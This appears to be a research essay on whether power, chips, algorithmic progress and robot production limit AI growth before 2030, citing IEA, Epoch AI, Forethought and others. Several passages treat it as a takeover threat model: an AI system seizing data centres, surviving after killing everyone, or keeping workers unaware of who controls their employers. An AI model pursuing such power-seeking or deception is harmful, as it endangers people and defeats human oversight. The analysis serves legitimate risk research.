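Transformers change the voltage between power lines and the equipment they supply, and the largest have recently taken two to four years to obtain. AI increases demand for transformers by adding data centres and by raising the amount of power each one uses. The IEA reports that the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and it expects another fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Some of the electronics that handle such loads depend on materials from a few producers, notably in China.

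Before connecting a new customer to the grid, a utility has to check whether its lines and power stations can serve that customer when demand is highest. If they can't, someone has to build more capacity first. In Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that large new sites might wait up to seven years for a connection.

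Some of this delay is avoidable. A grid has to be big enough to meet peak demand, so it has spare capacity for most of the year. The IEA recommends that grid operators connect data centres sooner if they agree to cut their demand, or switch to their own generators, when the grid is short of power. This adds computing capacity without adding power stations, but only until the spare capacity is used up.

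New transmission lines are the slowest part of the grid to build. TechRadar reports that they take three to five times as long as renewable projects, which take one to five years. If a solar farm takes two years to build, the line that carries its power to a distant city could take six to ten.

A solar farm beside the data centre can power it without a grid connection, but the farm has to be large. Even in a sunny place, panels average only about a quarter of their rated output, so supplying a constant 1 GW takes about 4 GW of panels, plus batteries for the night. If the night and the dim hours around it last 14 hours, the batteries must store about 14 gigawatt-hours.

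Global solar manufacturing could support a large share of AI's growth. The IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecasts that the world's solar output will rise by more than 600 TWh each year. The 33 GW that Dean forecasts will be added in 2027 would use about 290 TWh a year if it ran constantly, roughly half of one year's increase. Solar systems designed to reproduce quickly might grow much faster, but developers now buy ordinary panels, for which they compete with other buyers.

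Nuclear power will add little before 2030. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has signed deals for more than 6 GW of nuclear power, and that another company plans to reuse retired US Navy reactors at an AI site in Tennessee. Restarted plants and the first small modular reactors are unlikely to run before 2028, even though those projects have already begun, so a reactor ordered in 2028 would start running much later.

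These waits change the hypothetical scenario in which an AI system needs new power stations between January 2028 and the end of 2030. The scenario allowed two years to build them. If turbines take three to five years to arrive, a gas plant ordered in January 2028 would open between 2031 and 2033, after the scenario ends. A solar farm could still be ready in time if it didn't need a new transmission line. Otherwise the system would have to obtain turbines that other buyers had ordered years earlier.

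### On-site generation and Colossus

Developers who can't wait for the grid build their own power stations. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, did this at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It said it built the site with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days in 2024, and doubled the number of chips in another 92 days.

xAI saved time on each of the slow parts. It used an empty appliance factory instead of putting up a new building. The local grid could supply only a small part of the power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers, which need little construction. It added batteries to smooth the load, and a 150-megawatt grid connection followed in 2025. For Colossus 2, a larger site nearby, it placed turbines on the grounds of a former power station across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

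At Dean's figure of 1,000 watts per H100, the first 100,000 chips needed about 100 megawatts. A site without a grid connection has to install more generating capacity than it uses, because turbines break down and the power draw of AI servers can swing by more than half of its rated level within a second. The IEA calculates that reliable on-site gas power requires 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand it serves. A 100-megawatt site would need 130 to 170 megawatts of turbines, and a 1-gigawatt site would need up to 1.7 gigawatts.

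Colossus is good evidence of how fast one determined company can move, but it is hard to generalise from it to the whole world. The building and the mobile turbines already existed, so 122 days is the time it took to assemble them. Willow Run similarly used Ford's spare capacity. Matching the 33 GW in Dean's forecast for 2027 would take 330 sites as large as the first Colossus, and the supply of mobile turbines would run out long before that. Larger turbines are subject to the queue described above, which overbuilding lengthens.

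Permits took longer than construction. Residents and environmental groups objected that xAI was running turbines without air pollution permits. The county did not approve permits for 15 of the turbines until July 2025, about a year after the site opened.

Many developers are now trying the same method. In August 2026, companies had plans for about 180 GW of new gas plants linked to US data centres, nearly as much as all the gas-fired capacity in the European Union, according to IEA figures in TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. But an earlier IEA satellite survey of US data-centre projects with on-site gas found that only about a fifth had begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects on-site gas to power 15 to 27 GW of data centres worldwide by 2030, and doubts that it will be faster than connecting to the grid for most of them.

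### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the easiest places in the United States to build a data centre. By July 2026, large customers had asked the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), for 474 GW of new connections, about 90% of it for data centres. That was more than five times the grid's record peak demand of 91 GW, set that month. POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott responded on 3 August by ordering an audit of every data centre in the queue.

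The same day, ERCOT stopped its first joint study of large new customers and stopped letting data centres of 75 megawatts or more start drawing power. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for data centres too.

The queue was far larger than what developers would build. Developers often apply in several places and build in one. The chair of the Public Utility Commission, which oversees ERCOT, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here." When ERCOT sorted the applications in September, it conditionally put 66 GW in its top tier and 128 GW in a tier for further study. It excluded another 302 GW from the joint study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Even the top tier would raise the state's peak demand by more than 70% if every project ran at full power during the peak.

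Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passed new laws. The environmental regulator started issuing permits again on 16 November, and one of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The stop on grid connections apparently continued, as there was no public notice by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT's reports were due on 10 December, a week before the commission was to discuss them, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

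The pause pushes developers towards on-site power. Sites that never connect to ERCOT's grid and sites in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside it may be exempt, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York also began a year-long halt on similar projects in July, and that local opposition blocked more than 75 US data-centre projects worth $130 billion in the first months of 2026. Forecasts based on factory output don't account for such decisions. A government can stop connections in a day, and an AI system that depended on them would have to persuade officials or build somewhere else.

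### Whether power will limit AI before 2030

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of fast growth in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the most advanced AI models to run on 10 GW by 2028, costing several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 GW by 2030, costing a trillion dollars. He proposed powering them with natural gas, and called the 100 GW cluster "surprisingly doable" because it would need only about 1,200 new wells.

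Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) argues that the forecast of a 100 GW cluster within six years is unrealistic and underestimates the difficulty of supplying energy. Supplying 100 GW would take about a hundred large power stations, and a company can't make many times more of an advanced product without also getting many times more of every component. People have to approve the plans, move the materials and do the work, and the essay argues that anything people must do is slow.

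The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues is more optimistic. It finds that energy and chip supply are both unlikely to stop AI models from growing at current rates before 2030.

Much of this disagreement is about whether the power has to be at a single site or can be a company's total. The 10 GW figure now looks reasonable for a company, though less so for a single site. Dean expects the leading company to have that much by the end of 2027, while the 93 sites that the IEA tracks will average a little over 0.5 GW when complete. The critique has held up well on the 100 GW figure, which looks far too high. One cluster of that size would exceed the 90 GW that the IEA expects AI to add worldwide by 2030.

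Its wider claim, that such a cluster would require "changing the entire world economy", is too strong. Running at full power all year, 100 GW would use 876 TWh. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports that the IEA expects world demand to grow by about 1,100 TWh a year, reaching 33,600 TWh in 2030. The cluster would therefore need less than 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, or about ten months of expected growth. The hard part is delivering that much electricity to one place in so few years.

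Bengio and colleagues can also be right about the largest models even if the IEA is right about slow growth overall, because a leading company can buy a growing share of the power, as it can with chips, and spread its computing across several sites.

Recent data also don't show clearly whether power is already a tighter limit than chip supply. Gartner's analyst says that power availability now constrains AI capacity, while the IEA lists chip packaging and memory alongside power equipment. Chip rental prices rose 30% in early 2026, but a shortage of either power or chips would make chips in operation scarce. Large numbers of finished chips waiting in warehouses for electricity would be better evidence that power was the main problem.

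Suppose an AI system controls the leading company's 10 GW at the start of 2028 and wants ten times the computing power by the end of 2030. If chips continue to gain 1.26x a year in energy efficiency, those made in 2030 will need half as much power for the same work. Even if all the new chips were that efficient, adding nine times the original computing power would take another 45 GW. That is half of what the IEA expects AI to add worldwide by 2030, so the system would have to outbid most other AI companies for turbines, transformers and grid connections, or take over their data centres.

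## How far AI can advance on the chips that already exist

Factories and power stations limit how fast computing power can grow, but AI developers can get more out of the computing power they have by improving algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much computation to train. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

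Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical computing power. If efficiency triples each year while the stock of chips grows 2.25x, effective compute grows 6.75x. If the stock stopped growing, effective compute would still triple each year.

The AI system in the earlier hypothetical scenario needed ten times its original computing power by the end of 2030. If its algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would gain the equivalent of that increase in 2.1 years without any new chips, though it would still need the robots.

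### The software-only argument

People already improve algorithms at something like this rate. The software-only argument is that AI systems could do it much faster. Once an AI system can do the work of a human AI researcher, its developer can run many copies of it on existing chips. The copies find better algorithms, which let the same chips run more copies or more capable ones, and these find further improvements.

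*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the number of AI copies as *AK*/*c*, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *K* is the computing power available to run the copies and *c* is the amount each copy needs. Doubling *A* therefore doubles the research workforce.

Alexander's essay in Astral Codex Ten gives the arithmetic behind AI 2027. About half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If algorithmic research went ten times as fast while computing power stayed constant, AI as a whole would improve five times as fast.

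Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the first AI systems that can fully automate AI development might create far more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. Limited computing power restricts how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation could take months. The paper argues that both obstacles are likely to slow progress, but that there are plausible ways around them.

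Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines a software intelligence explosion as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective compute in under a year without more hardware, and tentatively puts the chance of one at 10–40%. At the current rate of 3x a year, the same gain would take 10.5 years (ln 100,000 / ln 3), so AI systems doing the research would have to make progress more than ten times as fast as people do now.

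### Whether research needs more chips

Finding better algorithms requires running experiments on chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this would slow them down depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

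*Y* = [*αK*^*ρ* + (1 − *α*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

Here *Y* is the pace of research, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight *α* measures the importance of computing power. The exponent *ρ* equals 1 − 1/*σ*, where *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily labour can replace computing power.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, *ρ* is −1. As labour grows without limit, *L*^−1 shrinks to zero and the formula reduces to 0.5^−1 = 2, so research can go at most twice as fast as today, however many AI researchers there are. With an elasticity of 0.8, *ρ* is −0.25 and the cap is 0.5^−4 = 16 times today's pace. At an elasticity of 1, the pace of research grows with the square root of labour and has no cap.

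| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace if *σ* = 0.5 | Pace if *σ* = 0.8 | Pace if *σ* = 1 | Pace if *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 14 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | No cap | No cap |

With equal weights, an explosion as Forethought defines it would need an elasticity of substitution above about 0.77, because a lower value caps research at less than 10.5 times today's pace. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, which gives a cap of between five and six times today's pace. Economic estimates in general range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives caps of roughly 2 to 100 times.

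The equal weights are also an assumption. In a company that minimises its costs, *α* equals computing power's share of current research spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries are about a third of the cost of training models. If computing power accounts for the other two-thirds, the cap at an elasticity of 0.8 falls from 16 to about 5.

Forethought considers manufacturing a poor guide to AI research. The economic estimates often come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many thousands. The estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Elasticities tend to be higher over long periods, perhaps because companies reorganise production around the more plentiful input. Fast-thinking AI systems might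 do that in days or weeks.

Better algorithms also let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. One objection is that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and these need more computing power as the models grow. Forethought replies that for ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing power. The number of these experiments the world could run therefore fell, but algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

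That is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, but it is weaker against a milder version, because AI companies hired many more researchers over the same period. At an elasticity of 0.8, ten times as many researchers with half as many experiments would still make progress 1.7 times as fast.

Forethought's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds low caps implausible. Unlimited AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early, so a cap below 10 seems too low. The estimate is an informed judgement, based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and Forethought concedes that a sceptic could accept a low cap.

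### Evidence from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity, which is the percentage rise in computing power per employee when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing power. They collected data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that time, so if it can easily replace labour, developers should have started using much more of it per employee.

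The first version counts all research computing power and gives an elasticity of 2.58. At that level, extra AI researchers could keep speeding up research on the same chips. The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power got cheaper. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

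| Data used | Elasticity, all research computing power | Elasticity, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 yearly observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but the last one matters more than that suggests because its elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which would put a cap on research. The cap would be high, at about 300 with equal weights, and the elasticity's margin of error includes 1.

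The data on computing power are also weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every developer's research computing power was one-third of its training computing power in every year, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's 90% estimate implies that OpenAI's research computing power that year was nine times its training computing power. An error in the assumed ratio would change the estimated elasticity if the true ratio shifted over time, but not if the error was constant. The assumption also puts training computing power on both sides of the second version's equation, which partly explains why that equation fits the data so closely.

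Whether a software-only explosion is possible depends largely on which of the two versions is used. In the model, algorithmic efficiency (*A*) improves at a rate proportional to *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*, where *F* is research effort from the production function, *φ* measures how past progress affects new discoveries, and *λ* accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires *φ* + *λ* to exceed 1, which earlier research found possible. If it is below 1, *φ* alone must exceed 1. With *φ* that high, a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

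Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the data and assumptions behind the debate are weaker than most people realise, and that experiments would do the most to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

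### Physical headroom

AI researchers may also need more chips to use the algorithms they find. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, examines whether a fast takeoff like the one in AI 2027 is possible. Josephson found that the algorithms that most improve large models are roughly the ones that take the most computing power to find and validate.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is the computing power used to train it. Better algorithms raise capability only until *A* equals *T*. After that, capability stays at *T*² until the developer gets more chips. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because their supply of chips kept growing. With a fixed supply, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit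 smaller models.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models this limit as physical headroom, which is the computing power available when software reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning broadly competent AI) divided by the amount AGI needs. Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and that the supply grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, which multiplies it by 1.28 each year.

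If the headroom is 8, hardware stays ahead of software. If it is 2, a chip shortage between AGI and superintelligence lengthens the transition. If it is 0.75, the shortage also delays AGI.

Burtsev offers these figures as illustrations, and the assumed growth is much slower than the growth forecast for the chip supply. A hundredfold rise takes 18.4 years at Burtsev's rate (ln 100 / 0.25). It takes 5.7 years at 2.25x a year (ln 100 / ln 2.25) and 8.8 years at the slower 1.69x a year that Dean's figures imply after 2027.

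With a headroom of 2, computing power must grow another 50-fold before superintelligence can run. That takes 15.6 years at Burtsev's growth rate and 4.8 years at 2.25x a year. The transition takes as long as the slower of software and hardware progress, so this wait lengthens it only in those of Burtsev's software scenarios where the software would be ready sooner.

| Strength of AI's feedback on research | AGI to superintelligence, software alone | With computing power growing 1.28x a year | With computing power growing 2.25x a year |
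|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.8 years | 15.6 years | 11.8 years |
| Strong | 2.7 years | 15.6 years | 4.8 years |
| Very strong | 5 months | 15.6 years | 4.8 years |

Faster chip production removes the delay if software improves slowly. If software could advance from AGI to superintelligence in five months, the wait for enough chips would still be almost five years. A very fast software explosion therefore requires either a large reserve of computing power or algorithms that greatly reduce how much superintelligence needs. If superintelligence needed only twice as much computing power as AGI, the chips already in place would be enough.

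Burtsev's model also includes a delay before an improvement in AI speeds up further research. Suppose each gain leads to a gain twice as large in the next generation of AI, even after accounting for ideas getting harder to find. If a generation takes six months, the gains can't double faster than every six months, even with an unlimited research workforce.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

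Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises that score by about 0.065 points. They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency, because both have grown about 3x a year. AI progress would therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain in the score raised research effort by at least about 15%.

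They estimate the actual effect at about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that using Claude makes them four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate.

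They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but that conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. Their figure of 3x a year covers only pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. Estimates for the whole process range from 3.5x to 10x. The threshold falls to about 13% per point at 3.5x and to 7% at 10x. Since 7% is below the estimated 9%, the feedback would already be strong enough at the 10x rate.

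Other evidence suggests a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than 3x a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress than the calculation assumes. AI's effect on research also seems to be increasing, so an average since early 2025 may understate its current strength.

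AI can speed up research a lot even if the feedback never becomes self-amplifying. In Burtsev's weakest scenario, such feedback still shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74.

Developers' own measurements show AI doing more of the work, but not how much faster the research goes:

- **Code:** Anthropic reported that the number of lines of code its engineers merged per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean proportionally more progress.
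- **Research decisions:** Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of human researchers. Its Mythos Preview model did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
- **Reported productivity:** Anthropic's fourfold figure comes from a staff survey. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4x to 2x.

METR also tested how much AI agents could speed up the training algorithm for NanoGPT, a small language model, if they had more money to spend. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence about AI research as a whole, but they suggest that buying more AI labour can stop helping quite early.

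Anthropic and OpenAI took their own measurements while their computing power was growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power is increasing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of the recent progress must come from this growth, so progress on a fixed stock of chips would probably be slower.

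In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR's estimate is subjective, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative because the evidence might help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

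## Robots, and when AI could do without people

Better algorithms get more work out of existing chips, but people still operate and repair the power grid, mine the quartz for silicon wafers and make new chips to replace old ones. In a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people, and Lee agrees.

### What would happen if AI killed everyone today

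Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone falling over dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would probably doom itself too. Its electricity comes from a grid that people run. Its chips last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and their engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship, so manuals would be a poor substitute for the engineers.

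The chips would take years to wear out. If each one lasted six years and production stopped at the end of 2027, more than half of the computing power would still work at the end of 2032, because chips made in 2027 would be 60% of the stock in Dean's forecast. All of it would have failed by the end of 2033. Electricity is the more urgent problem, because most power stations need regular fuel, operators and repairs.

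An AI could avoid this fate by waiting until it no longer needed people. AI Impacts replies that the AI would first have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain, and that such tests would be hard to hide. But if AI companies and chip manufacturers race to automate their own work, as Cotra expects, they would run those tests themselves.

Another option is to keep people working, through persuasion or force. AI Impacts considers this much harder than winning over a small, selected group, because the people with the necessary skills live all over the world. That is a strong objection to a plan based on force, but a weaker one if workers stay in their jobs without knowing who ultimately controls the companies that pay them.

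A reader commenting on the AI Impacts essay accepts that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but objects that the essay overlooks partial solutions. For example, a data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could keep running after the grid failed. The essay makes a good case against sudden extinction in the near future, but it doesn't estimate how long an AI would have to wait before it could do without people. That depends largely on how quickly factories can make robots.

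### Robot production today

Denain and Rivière's study for Epoch AI, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026), estimates the current production of five kinds of robot and its growth since 2022. The last column converts the study's doubling times into annual growth factors.

| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4x |
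| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3x |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09x |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22x |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29x |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this projection because production has grown from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing, since the robots can't yet do much useful work. Denain and Rivière consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable. Customers use these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers now sell basic models for about $1,600, over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics charges.

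Growth in humanoid production seems to have slowed a little in 2026 but is still very fast. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the same starting figure as the Epoch AI study. Counterpoint Research (2026) expects shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026, a growth of about 3.1x and a doubling time of just over seven months. Manufacturers had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026).

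Other counts differ widely. Estimates for 2025 range from 13,000, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the research firm Omdia, to 18,000, which CGTN (2026) attributes to its competitor IDC. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives estimates from 19,100 to over 30,000, while *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) cites a Chinese industry body's claim of more than 40,000. At current growth rates, a twofold error in the starting figure moves a long-range forecast by only six or seven months.

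What the robots do matters more than how many are shipped. According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research and data collection. Manufacturing and warehouses together took 18%, or about 4,000 robots, and those deployments are still listed as trials in the December figures. So the number of humanoids is growing much faster than the amount of useful work they do.

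By contrast, robotic arms are useful, but their production grows slowly. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, bringing the number in use to 5 million. The federation expects 806,000 installations in 2029, according to ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026). At that growth rate, annual installations would double about every nine years.

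### How wars have changed production growth

A robot that could do most manual work cheaply would be in enormous demand. To estimate how much faster production might then grow, Denain and Rivière compared annual production growth before and after six wartime surges in demand. Dividing the growth rate after a surge by the rate before it shows how much growth accelerated.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Acceleration |
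|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25x | 2.8x | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57x | 4.47x | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32x | 1.91x | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0x | 4.65x | 4.65 |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11x | 1.32x | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0x | 1.7x | 1.70 |

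They use a range of 1.4 to 2.2, which leaves out both rubber and drones. Leaving out rubber is reasonable because the industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government funding. Leaving out drones is harder to justify, because Denain and Rivière name drone production among their most comparable cases. The drone case may show how production can start, since manufacturers began in small workshops without conventional factories and reached more than 2 million drones a year.

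Multiplying current growth by 1.4 to 2.2 gives doubling times of five to eight months for quadrupeds. Denain and Rivière give 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. For arms alone, growth of 1.09x a year becomes 1.5x to 2.4x, which doubles production every 10 to 20 months.

For humanoids, they imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They assume that by then production has reached 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to 2.5x a year, a doubling every nine months. Growth then accelerates to between 3.5x and 5.5x a year, which brings production to roughly 10 to 30 million a year three years later.

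Wartime growth may be too high or too low a benchmark. Robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table, so manufacturers could raise far more money. But wartime governments could order whole industries to convert, as the United States did with its car factories, and companies can't do that to each other.

### Factories and parts

Denain and Rivière also estimate how quickly robot factories could be built for a surge. In China, a factory could take as little as 6 to 9 months if cost didn't matter, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, but converting a car plant takes 6 to 10 months.

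One estimate of the floor space needed to make 10 million robots a year starts from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory in the United States. Its owner, Agility, aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. Discounting this target to 6,000 gives 0.09 robots per square foot, so making 10 million a year would require about 110 million square feet, or 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000.

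RoboFab makes 150 to 500 robots a year, so even the discounted target is 12 to 40 times its current output. Car factories support the estimate better, since they make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot.

Figure, an American company, says its factory went from making one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days. Running nonstop at that rate, the factory would make about 8,800 a year, less than a thousandth of 10 million. Tesla has been slower. In July 2026 it gave investors no production figure for its Optimus robot, and Elon Musk called the robot "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made," according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026).

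Parts limit humanoid production more than factories do. The table shows how many humanoids the world's current production of each part could supply if no other industry used any.

| Part | Humanoids per year | Multiple of 2025 production |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 31 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 31 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1,000,000 | 62 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 | 78 |
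| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 | 94 |
| Motion controllers | 3,750,000 | 234 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 | 284 |

Cameras, batteries and wiring are left out because the world makes far more of them than robots could use. Reducers are the scarcest parts. A motor spins fast but with little force, and a reducer slows the rotation to produce the force a joint needs. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and each humanoid in the study uses six, which gives the limit of 500,000 humanoids a year.

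Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production, because it requires micrometre rather than nanometre precision and doesn't need cleanrooms. Denain and Rivière expect it to quadruple by 2030 without any surge in demand, and consider a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand does surge. That would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Their count assumes fairly simple hands. Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers adopted similar designs, each robot might need three times as many reducers. The same supply would then support only about 2 to 5 million humanoids. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such estimates are speculative, because robots have no standard list of parts and most companies don't publish theirs.

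Geography could also slow the growth of robot production. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026) reports that the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and related parts in late July. If such bans last, an AI system that operates mainly through American companies would have to build its robots where new factories take longest to build.

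### Robot production in 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits to give ranges for the yearly production rate at the end of 2030, three years after the imagined surge in demand. Manufacturers would spend much of the first year building factories.

| Type of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible but harder | Near the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
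| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The figures for humanoids are lower than the wartime comparison suggested, mainly because of reducers and the time it takes to build factories, but they are still far above ordinary market forecasts. IDC (2026) expects shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030, about a third of the lowest figure in the table.

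Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers, managers and workers run the factories. They mostly set aside robots that build robots, and they don't model a superintelligent AI directing the work. Their ranges could therefore be too low for a takeover scenario, particularly after the first few waves of production. In final assembly, though, replacing people with robots might not help much at first. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take at most about 120,000 factory workers, and manufacturers could train them while the factories were being built. AI would help more if it could speed up reducer production or design robots that need fewer reducers.

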